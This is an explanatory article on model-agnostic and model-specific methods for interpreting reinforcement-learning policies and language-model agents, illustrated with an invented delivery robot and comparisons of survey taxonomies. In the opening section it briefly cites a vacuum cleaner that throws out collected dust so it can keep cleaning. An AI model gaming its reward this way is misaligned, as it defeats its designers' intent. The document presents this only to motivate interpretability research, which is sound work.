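# Model-agnostic and model-specific methods for interpreting neural networks that make sequential decisions

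## Neural networks that decide in sequence, and what it means to explain them

Some neural networks make decisions in sequence. They choose an action, receive a new input that depends partly on that action, and choose again, often thousands of times before a task ends. A network that classifies photographs, by contrast, gives one answer for each photograph, and that answer does not affect the next photograph. Networks that decide in sequence play video games and board games, control robots, and drive language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or an airline's booking system. Interpreting such a network means explaining accurately, in terms a person can follow, why it acts as it does. This is hard because nobody wrote the rule that the network follows. A training procedure set its weights, the numbers that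 determine its output, and a person cannot find the reasons for its actions simply by reading those numbers.

Many of these networks are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, collects numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more. People want explanations of them mostly for practical reasons. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) names driving and medicine as fields where people need to inspect what a network has learned before they deploy it. A network can also collect rewards in a way nobody intended. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that throws out the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning.

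### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning starts from a mathematical model called the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent, or decision-maker, takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) defines the process by five components: the set of states, the set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the present state must include anything from the past that still matters.

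Take an invented example. A delivery robot has two input features, each true or false: there is an obstacle ahead, and the battery is low. That makes four states. The robot has two actions, stopping and driving on, and stopping lets it recharge. A small neural network turns the two features into probabilities:

| Obstacle ahead | Battery low | Probability of stopping | Probability of driving on |
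|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| no | yes | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |

These numbers come from the robot's policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, which here is computed by a neural network. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy like the robot's gives a probability for each possible action.

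Training aims at a high return, meaning the total reward, usually discounted, that an agent collects from a given moment on. Write rₜ for the reward at step t and γ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The return is then

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The book *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the discount factor γ with an example. When γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does slightly better by reaching the reward sooner. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

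The Q-value of an action is the return expected from taking that action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the robot has a clear road and a low battery, a delivery earns a reward of 10, nothing else earns anything, and γ is 0.9. If stopping to recharge leads to a delivery five steps later, the Q-value of stopping is 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. Driving on would deliver the parcel in two steps, but if the battery dies on the way half the time, the Q-value of driving on is 0.5 × 10 × 0.9², or about 4.1. Stopping is better, although it earns no immediate reward. Its advantage comes entirely from what happens later, which neither input feature describes.

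### How a network comes to hold a policy

A table is enough for four states, but no table could hold a row for every possible Atari 2600 screen, which has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours. A network instead computes its output from the state, even when that state did not appear in training.

It can do so in two common ways. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to estimate Q-values. They reduced each frame to 84 × 84 grey pixels and fed in the last four frames together. The final layer had one output unit for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, so a single pass through the network gave a Q-value for every action. The policy was to take the action with the highest Q-value, although during training the program sometimes acted at random to explore. Each training step moved the estimate for the chosen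 action towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value that an earlier version of the network gave for the next state.

A network can also output the policy itself. The network in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) ends in a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A separate output estimates the value of the state, which is the return expected from that state onward. The training objective favoured spread-out probabilities, because a policy that settles on one action too early can get stuck with a poor one. A trained policy may therefore resemble the robot's, which stops with probability 0.7 on a clear road with a low battery, even where stopping always has the higher Q-value.

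The choice of output affects what there is to explain. Q-values at least put the alternative actions on a common scale of predicted reward, whereas action probabilities show how likely the network is to stop but not the expected benefit of stopping.

The input often reveals only part of the state. A still frame of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving. A view of a door in a maze, an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, could come from many places, each of which may call for a different action. One remedy is to stack several frames. Another is to use a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary of earlier inputs from step to step. Its action then depends on that summary as well as the current input, so an explanation based only on the current input can miss the cause.

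### What sequence adds to the task of explanation

For a single decision, a policy looks much like a classifier because it maps features to an output. Gajcin and Dusparic accept this and note that it is why researchers have applied several explanation methods for classifiers to policies. They use a small grid world to show what such methods leave out. An agent has to pick up a key of any colour and open the lock of the same colour, and some squares are ice, which carries a small chance of a large penalty. If someone asks why the agent moved right, a list of the squares that mattered most at that moment would leave out three good answers: the agent picked up the blue key earlier, the blue lock lies some way off in that direction, or, if the move crosses ice, training left the agent preferring speed to safety.

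Their claim that causes can lie in the past or the future needs qualification. A network without memory computes its action from the present state alone. The blue key can affect the move only if the state records that the agent is holding it, and a lock the agent has not reached cannot affect anything yet. The past explains how the agent came to be in this state, and the future explains why training favoured this response or, if the network computes a forecast internally, what that forecast is about. An explanation can show what in the input or the network produced an action without showing what the action is good for, and vice versa. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a given network computes anything that deserves to be called a plan.

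Actions also change later inputs. Statisticians usually assume that data points are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that sequential prediction breaks this assumption, because what an agent observes next depends on what it did before. Mnih and colleagues describe this effect in training. If the best-rated action is to move left, samples from the left-hand side dominate the data, and if the best-rated action switches to moving right, samples from the right-hand side dominate instead. This makes it hard to decide which states an explanation should cover. An explanation of a classifier can draw on its training set, but a policy has no such fixed set, only the states it happens to visit. A simplified copy of the policy that errs once may reach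 states that the original never does.

Delayed rewards also make sequential decisions harder to explain. In Atari games, the reward for an action can arrive thousands of time steps later. Working out which earlier actions deserve the credit is known as the credit assignment problem. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) lists this problem, delayed rewards and dependent data among the reasons why so few explanation methods had addressed reinforcement learning by then. The shortage has since eased, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Credit assignment is still a problem, because anyone who wants to explain a lost game has to find the moves that lost it before explaining why the network made them.

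No one labels an agent's individual actions as correct. Someone studying a classifier can pick out the photographs it got wrong and ask what misled it. A reward measures how well things went but doesn't show what the agent should have done instead. Even the target for a Q-value comes partly from the network's own earlier estimates, so the Q-values in a trained network are approximations. Any errors in them carry over into an explanation that cites them, such as "stopping was worth 5.9 and driving on 4.1".

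The same difficulties arise with language-model agents. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations of these agents should address the trajectory, the whole run of states, actions and observations, because success or failure depends on the run rather than on any one output. They had a language model read the logs of 50 airline customer-service tasks and mark six kinds of fault. One fault, losing track of the state of the task, appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict success from the six marks and computed attributions, which are scores measuring how much each input feature contributed to an output. The scores ranked the faults plausibly across all the runs but did not show where any particular run had gone wrong.

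This is a weak test of attribution because the scores described the statistical model, not the agent's network, and the sample is small. The percentages also imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper elsewhere reports 28 and 22. The distinction is more convincing than the experiment, since an engineer cannot tell from a ranking of common faults which step to repair in a particular failed run.

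### Kinds of explanation, and two standards for judging them

A post-hoc method explains a network that has already been trained. It might produce a heat map over the game screen, or a simpler policy that imitates the network. A policy is interpretable by design if its makers built or trained it so that people can read the policy, or part of its output, directly. The usual example is a small decision tree. Glanois and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and "explainability" for post-hoc work. But many papers use the two words interchangeably, as Krajna and colleagues observe, so the word in a paper's title doesn't reliably indicate which kind of method the paper offers.

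A local explanation explains one decision, while a global explanation explains the whole policy. "The robot stopped just now because there was an obstacle" is local. "The robot stops for obstacles, and on a clear road it usually stops when the battery is low" is global. Even for this robot, a local explanation can be hard to find. With an obstacle ahead and a low battery, it stops with probability 0.9. Removing only the low battery leaves the probability at 0.9, and removing only the obstacle lowers it to 0.7, but removing both lowers it to 0.1. Testing one feature at a time would therefore make neither seem to matter much, even though together they account for most of the probability of stopping. Both local and global explanations can come from methods that look inside the network or from methods that use only its inputs and outputs.

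Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the network does or how it does it. An explanation can be accurate about one and not the other. The rule "stop if there is an obstacle or the battery is low" gives the robot's more probable action in all four states, but it does not distinguish a probability of 0.7 from one of 0.9, and it might not resemble the network's internal arithmetic at all. Milani and colleagues define fidelity more narrowly, as faithfulness to the model's prediction, which covers only what the network does. Researchers measure fidelity in several ways, and a high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on another.

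Usability is how well people can understand an explanation and complete a task with it. It depends on the person as well as on the explanation. A heat map that helps a developer find a bug may be useless to a passenger. Milani and colleagues describe two related notions, relevancy (whether an explanation gives insight to a particular audience) and cognitive load (how much mental effort it takes), and concede that both are hard to measure. Someone who works alongside the delivery robot could remember the one-line rule and use it to guess the robot's next action. The full table of probabilities is more exact, but it is almost as easy to use only because the robot has four states.

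## What separates model-agnostic from model-specific methods

Model-agnostic methods use only a network's inputs and outputs, so they apply to any network. Model-specific methods use the internals of a particular kind of network. For example, anyone who can repeatedly put the delivery robot in each of its four states can estimate its table of probabilities by counting how often it stops. Finding out how the network computes those probabilities requires more information, such as its weights. Researchers were already making this distinction in the 1990s, under other names.

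### Rule extraction in the 1990s

In the mid-1990s, several groups were trying to turn trained networks, mostly small classifiers, into lists of if-then rules. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorted the techniques by "translucency", the degree to which a technique has access to the network's internal representation. Decompositional techniques derive rules for each hidden and output unit from its weights, then merge these into rules for the whole network. Pedagogical techniques treat the network as a black box and look for rules that lead directly from its inputs to its outputs. Eclectic techniques combine elements of both. Diederich (2008) later restated the scheme in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*.

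Fu's KT algorithm is decompositional. *Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998) describes it as searching the weights leading into each hidden unit for combinations of inputs that push the unit past a threshold. The algorithm writes each combination as a rule about that unit, then substitutes rules into one another until only inputs and outputs remain. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN works from outside the network, using it as what Duch, in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, calls an oracle. It queries the network with one input after another and grows a decision tree from the outputs.

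*Methodology for Knowledge Extraction from Trained Artificial Neural Networks* (Bondarenko and Aleksejeva, 2018) equates pedagogical methods with model-agnostic ones, which is nearly right. However, Corbett-Clark allows a pedagogical technique to use the network's weights as long as its rules do not copy the network's structure. One technique Corbett-Clark lists as pedagogical, DEDEC, uses the weights to rank the inputs before searching for rules, so it cannot be applied to a network that can only be queried for outputs.

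The 1995 survey also set four criteria for the quality of extracted rules:

- Accuracy: the rules classify new examples correctly.
- Fidelity: the rules mimic the network.
- Consistency: networks from different training sessions yield rules that classify new examples the same way.
- Comprehensibility: there are few rules, with few conditions in each.

Accuracy and fidelity pull apart wherever the network is wrong, because a faithful rule then has to be wrong too.

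An imitation can have a high fidelity score and still get most rare cases wrong. Diederich trained a support vector machine, a classifier that isn't a neural network, to detect an emotion in business news, and then trained a decision tree to imitate it on 120 articles. The tree disagreed with the classifier on only 1.7% of the articles it had learned from. In cross-validation, which tests a tree on articles held out of its training, the error rose to 13.3%, and the tree got nearly all of the eight positive articles wrong. A tree that always answered no would have disagreed on only 6.7%. Anyone who imitates a policy whose most important action is rare, such as an emergency stop, faces the same risk.

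### The case for leaving the network closed

The term "model-agnostic" owes much to a short position paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. In it, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued mainly against using only models simple enough to read, and less against methods that look inside a network. They wrote that developers should be free to use the most accurate model and to choose the form and vocabulary of the explanation. The form should be flexible because one user wants a few rules and another will go through thousands. A free choice of vocabulary lets an explanation refer to words even if the model works on lists of numbers that stand for words. They added that a team can replace the model without retraining its users to read a new sort of explanation, and can compare two candidate models in the same terms.

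Christoph Molnar's chapter *Methods Overview* reduces model-agnostic methods to four steps, which it credits to Scholbeck and colleagues: sample some data, intervene on it, get the model's predictions, and aggregate the results. To measure how much the battery matters to the robot, someone could sample states from its log, compute the network's probability of stopping with the battery feature set to "low" and then to "not low" in each state, and average the differences. If the log contains all four states equally often, the average is 0.3. It is 0 if the robot always had an obstacle ahead and 0.6 if the road was always clear. All three figures are correct, but they differ because the sampled states differ, and for a policy those states depend on where the policy goes.

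LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues use as their illustration, aggregates by fitting a small readable model g to the network f in the neighbourhood of one input x. It chooses the g that minimises

L(f, g, Πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates f, Πₓ gives more weight to inputs near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Take the robot with an obstacle ahead and a low battery, let g be a weighted sum, and for simplicity count all four states as equally near. The best fit is a stopping probability of 0.25, plus 0.5 if there is an obstacle, plus 0.3 if the battery is low. It is off by 0.15 in every state, and in the very state it should explain it gives 1.05, which is not a probability. A weighted sum has no way to express that either condition is enough by itself. A closer weighting would improve the fit at x, and an extra term for the combination would make it exact,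 at some cost in simplicity.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with model-agnostic methods. A complex model may have no readable global explanation, and local explanations can contradict one another because the model uses the same feature differently for different inputs. Some legal settings may require an exact explanation, which an approximation can't provide. It is also harder to turn a user's objection into a correction when the method doesn't use the model's internal parts.

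### Identical outputs, identical explanations

Besides checking whether a method uses only inputs and outputs, we can test the explanations it produces. By this test, a method is model-agnostic if it always gives the same explanation for any two networks that produce the same output for every input. If the method samples at random, it must give both networks the same explanations with the same probabilities. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed this condition under the name "implementation invariance", as a requirement on attributions rather than a definition of model-agnostic. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes that it extends easily to other kinds of explanation.

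Here are two networks that could drive the delivery robot. Let o be 1 if there is an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the battery is low and 0 otherwise.

Network A: P(stop) = 0.1 + 0.8o + 0.6 × max(0, 2b − 2o − 1)

Network B: P(stop) = 0.1 + 0.8o + 0.6b − 0.6 × max(0, 2o + 2b − 3)

Each network has one hidden unit, the term that starts with "max". It is active only when the battery is low and the road is clear in network A, and only when the battery is low and there is an obstacle in network B. Both networks reproduce the robot's table exactly: 0.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9. No one could tell which network the robot uses by watching it in its four states, however long they watched. But the correct answer to "does the network compute the combination of an obstacle and a low battery?" differs between the two networks, so any method that answers it correctly for both must fail the test.

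Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the credit an input receives shouldn't depend on which wiring training happens to settle on. They regard this dependence as a defect in DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which use special rules to pass a network's output score back through its layers to the inputs. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) starts from a version of the image classifier VGG19 in which parts of the picture have no influence on the output, and adds two neurons that collect activity from those parts and cancel each other out. The output stays the same for every picture, but one variant of LRP now assigns nearly all the credit to the parts that have no influence.

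This is clearly an error in an attribution. But the objection does not apply to someone who wants to know how the network computes its output, because that person is studying the network's internal structure.

### Borderline cases

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. It depends only on the function the network computes, so gradients pass the identical-outputs test, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out. Their method, integrated gradients, also passes because it averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral input to the actual one and multiplies the average by the change in each input. But computing a gradient efficiently means running the network backwards, which requires its weights. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) classifies methods by access and therefore counts gradient methods as model-specific,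 which is also the usual convention.

Someone who can only query a network can estimate its gradient by slightly changing one input at a time. For the Atari networks of Mnih and colleagues, this takes 28,224 extra queries per decision, one for each input pixel, while someone with access to the weights needs one backward pass per output. This method fails if the network returns only its chosen action, because a tiny change to one input almost never changes that action.

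In the robot example, the two networks agree in all four states but have different gradients, because they disagree at inputs that never occur, such as half an obstacle. With an obstacle and a low battery, network A's gradients are 0.8 for the obstacle and 0 for the battery. Network B's are −0.4 and −0.6, as if an obstacle made stopping less likely. So gradients pass the test only if "every input" includes impossible ones. Perturbation methods run a similar risk when they blank out part of a game screen, because the network may then be given a picture that the game could never produce.

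Whether a method that uses Q-values is model-agnostic depends on what counts as the network's output. If the network outputs Q-values, a method can use them without looking inside; otherwise, the investigator has to take them from a separate network or estimate them. Suppose one robot network gives Q-values of 5.9 for stopping and 4.1 for driving on, and another gives 11.8 and 8.2. If both pick the action with the higher value, they behave identically, but an explanation that cites the gap between the two values will differ between them. A method that gives such explanations is therefore model-agnostic only if the output is taken to be the Q-values rather than the action.

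Other methods need a simulator, a program that can start from a chosen state and play out what follows. These methods may be model-agnostic, treating the network as a black box, but they are specific to the environment because they explain the policy together with its surroundings. If the charger is moved closer, for example, the consequences of driving on change even though the network does not. These methods may be unusable where no good simulator exists, as with many medical decisions.

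A method can be model-specific even if the model it explains was not designed to be interpretable. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, give the example of guided backpropagation, which scores inputs by running a particular kind of network backwards. Researchers apply it after training to networks that were not built to be readable. Model-specific and model-agnostic methods can also give the same result. Molnar observes that in a linear model, a feature's Shapley value, usually classed as a model-agnostic attribution, equals the feature multiplied by its coefficient, minus the average of that product over the data.

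The word "model" is confusing in this field because it has two meanings. In "model-agnostic" it means the network under study, here the policy, while in "model-based reinforcement learning" it means a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward so that the agent can plan ahead. The two distinctions are independent, so a model-agnostic method can explain an agent trained by model-based reinforcement learning, and a model-specific method can explain a model-free agent, which has no explicit model of its environment.

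### A ladder of access

These cases fit badly into two boxes. It is more informative to state what a method needs:

| Access | What it adds | With the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Whether a change of input changes the choice | It usually stops when an obstacle appears |
| Action probabilities | How far a change of input shifts the choice | On a clear road, a low battery raises the chance of stopping from 0.1 to 0.7 |
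| Q-values | The predicted return of each alternative | 5.9 for stopping, 4.1 for driving on |
| Simulator | What follows from each action | How often the battery dies if the robot drives on |
| Gradients | Sensitivity to all inputs at once | 0.8 for the obstacle in network A, −0.4 in network B |
| Hidden activity | What the network computes on the way to its output, and what changes if someone alters it | Network B has a unit for the combination of obstacle and low battery |
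| Control of training | A new network, made to be easier to explain | Retraining it as a small decision tree |

The levels of access are not strictly cumulative. A company may have a network's weights but no simulator, while an outside tester may have only the simulator. The highest level, control over training, was in use early on. Corbett-Clark describes a 1993 training scheme by Blasig that pushed as many weights as possible to zero and made the hidden units behave like on-off switches, so that short rules would describe the trained network.

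*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies a coarser version of this idea to investigations of AI failures, distinguishing three levels by what an investigator can obtain. White-box access includes the weights and training data. Grey-box access covers system prompts, logs and records of tool calls, but not the weights. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. A business that runs an agent on another company's language model typically has grey-box access, so it can inspect much of the agent's inner workings but not those of the network.

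### What each kind of access is good for

The strongest reason to look inside a network is that some questions are about its internal mechanisms, which Calderon and Reichart say model-agnostic methods cannot explain. The advantage of looking inside is less certain if the aim is only to predict what the network will do. *Pando* (2026) studies language models trained to follow a planted decision rule. It proves a limit on how much an internal method can improve predictions of a model's answers once an evaluator has queried the model and read its explanation. If prompting alone yields a sufficient description of the rule, black-box access can match any method that looks inside. The robot is an extreme case, since its table already gives every prediction. An Atari network accepts far more screens than anyone could test, so internal evidence may point to behaviour that no query triggered.

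*UNBOX* (2026) used only output probabilities to describe what image classifiers had learned, and in several cases it performed nearly as well as methods that use weights, gradients or the full training data. The result doesn't show that the same would hold for a policy.

The literature is inconsistent about which methods are faster. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) observes that black-box tools can take longer because they get all their information from repeated queries. Bondarenko and Aleksejeva write that decompositional methods should generally run faster, but give them the lowest mark for speed in a table of their own estimates. Both assessments can be right about particular methods, because a backward pass takes little compute, while a search through combinations of weights can grow exponentially.

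Allen and colleagues note that model-agnostic explanations are directly comparable, so a researcher can train several kinds of model and check whether they all rely on the same features. They also note that model-specific explanations are usually easier to analyse mathematically, which helps to establish when they will be correct.

Calderon and Reichart expect regulators to prefer model-agnostic methods because they can use one set of test cases for every product. They also used a language model to label about 2,000 papers on interpreting language systems, and found that fields outside language processing rarely used explanations of internal components. They attribute the popularity of LIME and the similar tool SHAP in those fields to easy-to-use software. If they are right, that popularity is some evidence of usability but very little evidence of fidelity.

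### Trouble with taxonomies

Even a carefully chosen label may not carry over from one taxonomy to another. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of building a taxonomy: by how a method works, by what it produces, by several separate dimensions (agnostic or specific being one), or by a mixture. Across the taxonomies, LIME appears as a surrogate model, as "explanation by simplification" and as a measure of feature importance. One taxonomy classes DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based, while another puts DeepLIFT under methods that exploit a network's structure and integrated gradients under perturbation.

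Some overlap between labels is harmless. For example, LIME is both a surrogate method and a feature-importance method, because it builds a surrogate whose coefficients measure importance. Speith's more serious complaint is about taxonomies that present overlapping categories as exclusive. Two of the taxonomies he reviewed have no category for local or visual explanations under model-specific methods, yet a gradient heat map of one decision is local, visual and model-specific.

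He recommends keeping the dimensions separate and allowing a method to have more than one value on some of them. This avoids the false exclusions, but the list of dimensions can keep growing. Sokol and Flach, whose work he reviews, list more than thirty, which he notes is too many to give an overview. For most purposes, it is enough to know what access a method needs and what question it answers. It is more useful to say that LIME needs action probabilities and estimates which inputs mattered near one state than to give any of its three labels.

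## Classification schemes made for sequential decisions

Most surveys of explainable reinforcement learning propose their own classification scheme. Saulières drew on twelve earlier surveys, found no consensus among them and added another scheme. The schemes differ mainly in which question comes first, and that question is rarely how much access a method needs to the network.

### Scope and timing

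The earliest of these schemes is taken directly from work on classifiers. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by scope (local or global) and by timing (post-hoc or "intrinsic", their word for interpretable by design). Twelve of the 15 methods in their table are post-hoc, and three of those twelve appear under both scopes.

They tie the model-agnostic/model-specific distinction to timing, writing that intrinsic methods are model-specific and post-hoc methods are usually model-agnostic. Their table includes an exception, a 2016 study of Atari networks that they list as post-hoc even though it works by grouping the networks' hidden activity. Guided backpropagation is another exception, so timing doesn't reliably show whether a method needs access to a network's internals.

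*TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, still describes classification by scope and timing as common. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) adds a third timing category for methods that change the learning algorithm so that it produces explanations during training.

Neither scope nor timing refers to rewards or later steps. Krajna and colleagues keep both axes and add four: how far ahead the explanation looks, whether the environment is random, whether the policy is random, and whether there is more than one agent. None of the six axes covers access to the network. How far ahead the explanation looks matters most for sequential decisions. If someone asks why a car stopped, a "reactive" explanation is that a pedestrian appeared in front of it, and a "proactive" explanation is that the car would otherwise have hit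 the pedestrian. They add that an experienced listener can often work out the proactive explanation from the reactive one. This works for the pedestrian example, but not for a move in Go whose usefulness becomes apparent much later.

### Parts of the agent and levels of explanation

Milani and colleagues classify explanations by the part of reinforcement learning they draw on. Feature importance covers the immediate context of one action, such as the obstacle in front of the delivery robot. "Learning process and MDP" covers influences from training or from the Markov decision process. For example, the battery may often have died in training when the robot kept driving. Policy-level explanations describe long-term behaviour, such as a cycle of delivering and recharging. They sorted 49 papers this way, sampled from 92 candidates. They excluded papers on multiple agents and papers that explain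 only the environment.

These categories do not sort methods by whether they need access to the network's internals. Feature importance includes saliency maps, which are heat maps that mark the important parts of a screen, whether they are made by altering the screen or from gradients. One policy-level subcategory, converting recurrent networks into a readable form, is model-specific by definition.

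Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that the categories overlap. For example, a policy written as a program counts as feature importance, although it also explains how the agent pursues long-term goals. They propose four headings (agent model, reward, state and task) and assign each method to one of them by its main aim, which someone still has to judge. Glanois and colleagues divide interpretable reinforcement learning in a similar way, into inputs, models of transitions and rewards, and decision-making.

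Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use four levels:

- Feature level: which parts of an observation mattered.
- State level: which steps of a run mattered.
- Dataset level: which training data mattered.
- Model level: policies that explain themselves, such as decision trees.

Despite its name, the model level is not a category for model-specific methods. The feature level includes both gradient methods and methods that only alter the input. The model level also includes a study that used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's hidden activity into simpler components, to examine how a language model approximates Q-learning. That study is model-specific, but the language model is not interpretable in itself the way a small tree is.

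*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) adapts a psychological model of how ordinary people explain behaviour. Its framework includes goals, expectations and dispositions as well as perceptions, actions and events. Qing and colleagues point out that existing methods fit only a much simpler version. Dazeley and colleagues sort methods into those that explain the effect of perception and those that explain the choice of action. The rest of the framework is better read as a list of explanations that researchers have yet to produce. Like the four levels, the framework does not classify methods separately by access.

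*Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2024) covers ten earlier reviews and 189 studies, and links methods to questions stakeholders might ask, such as how to get the agent to do a particular thing. This is probably the most convenient approach for someone who wants to solve a problem rather than learn a taxonomy.

### What is explained, and how

Saulières classifies methods by what they explain and how they explain it. A method can explain a policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a particular action. Saulières lists ways of explaining each of these. For a policy, they are making it readable, summarising it, making the Markov decision process readable, and presenting the agent's behaviour visually.

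The model-agnostic/model-specific distinction is part of the "how", as is the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc. This is a sensible place for it, because two methods can explain the same action with different access to the network. However, the headings do not follow the distinction consistently. One group of action-level methods, called "model-agnostic approach", consists of works that use SHAP or LIME, but five of its 13 SHAP works use DeepSHAP, which needs the network's internals and which Saulières describes as specific to neural networks. Ten works that alter the screen and observe the output, which does not require access to the internals, are grouped with the saliency maps instead.

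### One copied tree under every scheme

The table shows where each scheme puts the same example, a decision tree copied from a network. For the delivery robot, such a tree might first check for an obstacle and stop if there is one, then check the battery and stop if it is low, and otherwise drive on. The last row is the scheme from *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), which combines three surveys, including those of Milani and colleagues and Saulières, into one list of explanation targets. The places marked "inferred" are based on the definitions of the categories, and the others are based on trees that the surveys cite.

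| Scheme | Question put first | Model-agnostic or model-specific | Place of the copied tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | How much is explained, and when? | Tied to timing | Post-hoc, both global and local |
| Krajna and colleagues | How far ahead does the explanation look? | Not an axis | Reactive: policy simplification |
| Milani and colleagues | Which part of reinforcement learning does it draw on? | Cuts across the categories | Feature importance |
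| Dazeley and colleagues | Which cause of behaviour does it cite? | Cuts across the categories | Perception (inferred) |
| Qing and colleagues | Which component is explained? | Cuts across the categories | Agent model (inferred) |
| Cheng and colleagues | At what level is the explanation? | Cuts across the categories | Model level |
| Saulières | What is explained, and how? | Part of "how" | Policy, by a surrogate model |
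| Rachum and colleagues | What is explained? | Left out | Policy |

Most of the schemes treat a decision tree copied from a network as an explanation of the policy. The clearest disagreement is over VIPER, a well-known method for making such trees, which Milani and colleagues classify under feature importance and Saulières classifies under policy. Both choices are defensible, because the whole tree describes the policy, while the path to one leaf shows which features led to one action. Saulières acknowledges that such methods also explain single actions, but classifies them by their main product, the readable policy. When Rachum and colleagues combined the surveys, they had to split feature importance in two, moving readable policies to "policy" and the rest to "action".

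Rachum and colleagues also distinguish the target of an explanation, which is the thing to be explained, from its source, which is the information used to explain it. This distinction accounts for much of the disagreement. "Feature importance" and "dataset level" name sources, while "policy" and "action" name targets. A copied tree and LIME can therefore each belong to two categories without contradiction.

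Some disagreements remain even on a single axis. Puiutta and Veith list one "soft" decision tree, which gives a probability for each branch instead of a yes or no, as both global and local. Krajna and colleagues list the same work as global only. The choice matters because a tree can be reliable as a global description and arbitrary as a local one. Suppose a second tree for the robot checks the battery before the obstacle but chooses the same action as the first tree in all four states. When there is an obstacle and the battery is low, the reason for stopping is the obstacle in the first tree and the battery in the second.

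How the tree is used also matters. Milani and colleagues warn that a tree trained to copy a network's policy explains an approximation of that policy. *STACHE* (2025), which classes such trees as global methods, also criticizes their gaps in fidelity. If engineers deploy the tree in place of the network, those gaps no longer make the explanation wrong, and the deployed policy is interpretable by design.

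Methods that deal with whole episodes are even harder to classify. EDGE, a method from 2021, learns to predict an episode's final reward and marks the time steps that mattered most. Saulières files it under sequences, Cheng and colleagues under states, Krajna and colleagues under consequences, and Milani and colleagues under decomposing the reward function.

### What the counts show

Saulières counts 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and 13 on sequences, counting some papers more than once. Whether policies outnumber actions depends on the classification scheme. The 176 include 55 works on policies in the form of trees, rules, equations or programs, which Milani and colleagues would mostly classify as feature importance. Moving all 55 to actions would put actions ahead, roughly 145 to 121. The 176 also include 49 works that make the environment easier to read, which Milani and colleagues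 exclude if they do nothing else.

Sequences are the least common target of explanation by either count. Of the 13 works that explain them, six compare what the agent did with an alternative sequence, four pick out the steps, states or actions that mattered most, and three make part of the decision process readable. Other works use sequences to explain something else: 13 use them to summarise a policy, and five show a sequence that an action might lead to.

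Rachum and colleagues report 192 papers on policies, 105 on actions, 17 on learning, 11 on trajectories and three on objectives. They pooled three surveys, and only Saulières's has a category for sequences, so the 11 papers on trajectories evidently come from an earlier version of the same count. The low number is therefore only weak confirmation that researchers neglect sequences.

Saulières suspects that the neglect comes from the influence of work on classifiers. Explanations of a classifier concern either one decision or the whole model, with nothing in between, and researchers who adopted those methods may have kept the same two targets. This is plausible, though nobody seems to have tested it. There is also a practical obstacle, because finding out whether another move would have saved a lost game requires a simulator or a learned model of what follows. Of the four works that pick out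 important elements, two train an extra model first and the other two use the environment's transition and reward functions.

In 2020, Puiutta and Veith found that most methods imitated a complex model instead of building a simple one, but this seems to have changed since. Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that build a surrogate. At least 12 of the 54 did not aim for interpretability, but the remaining 42 still outnumber the surrogates.

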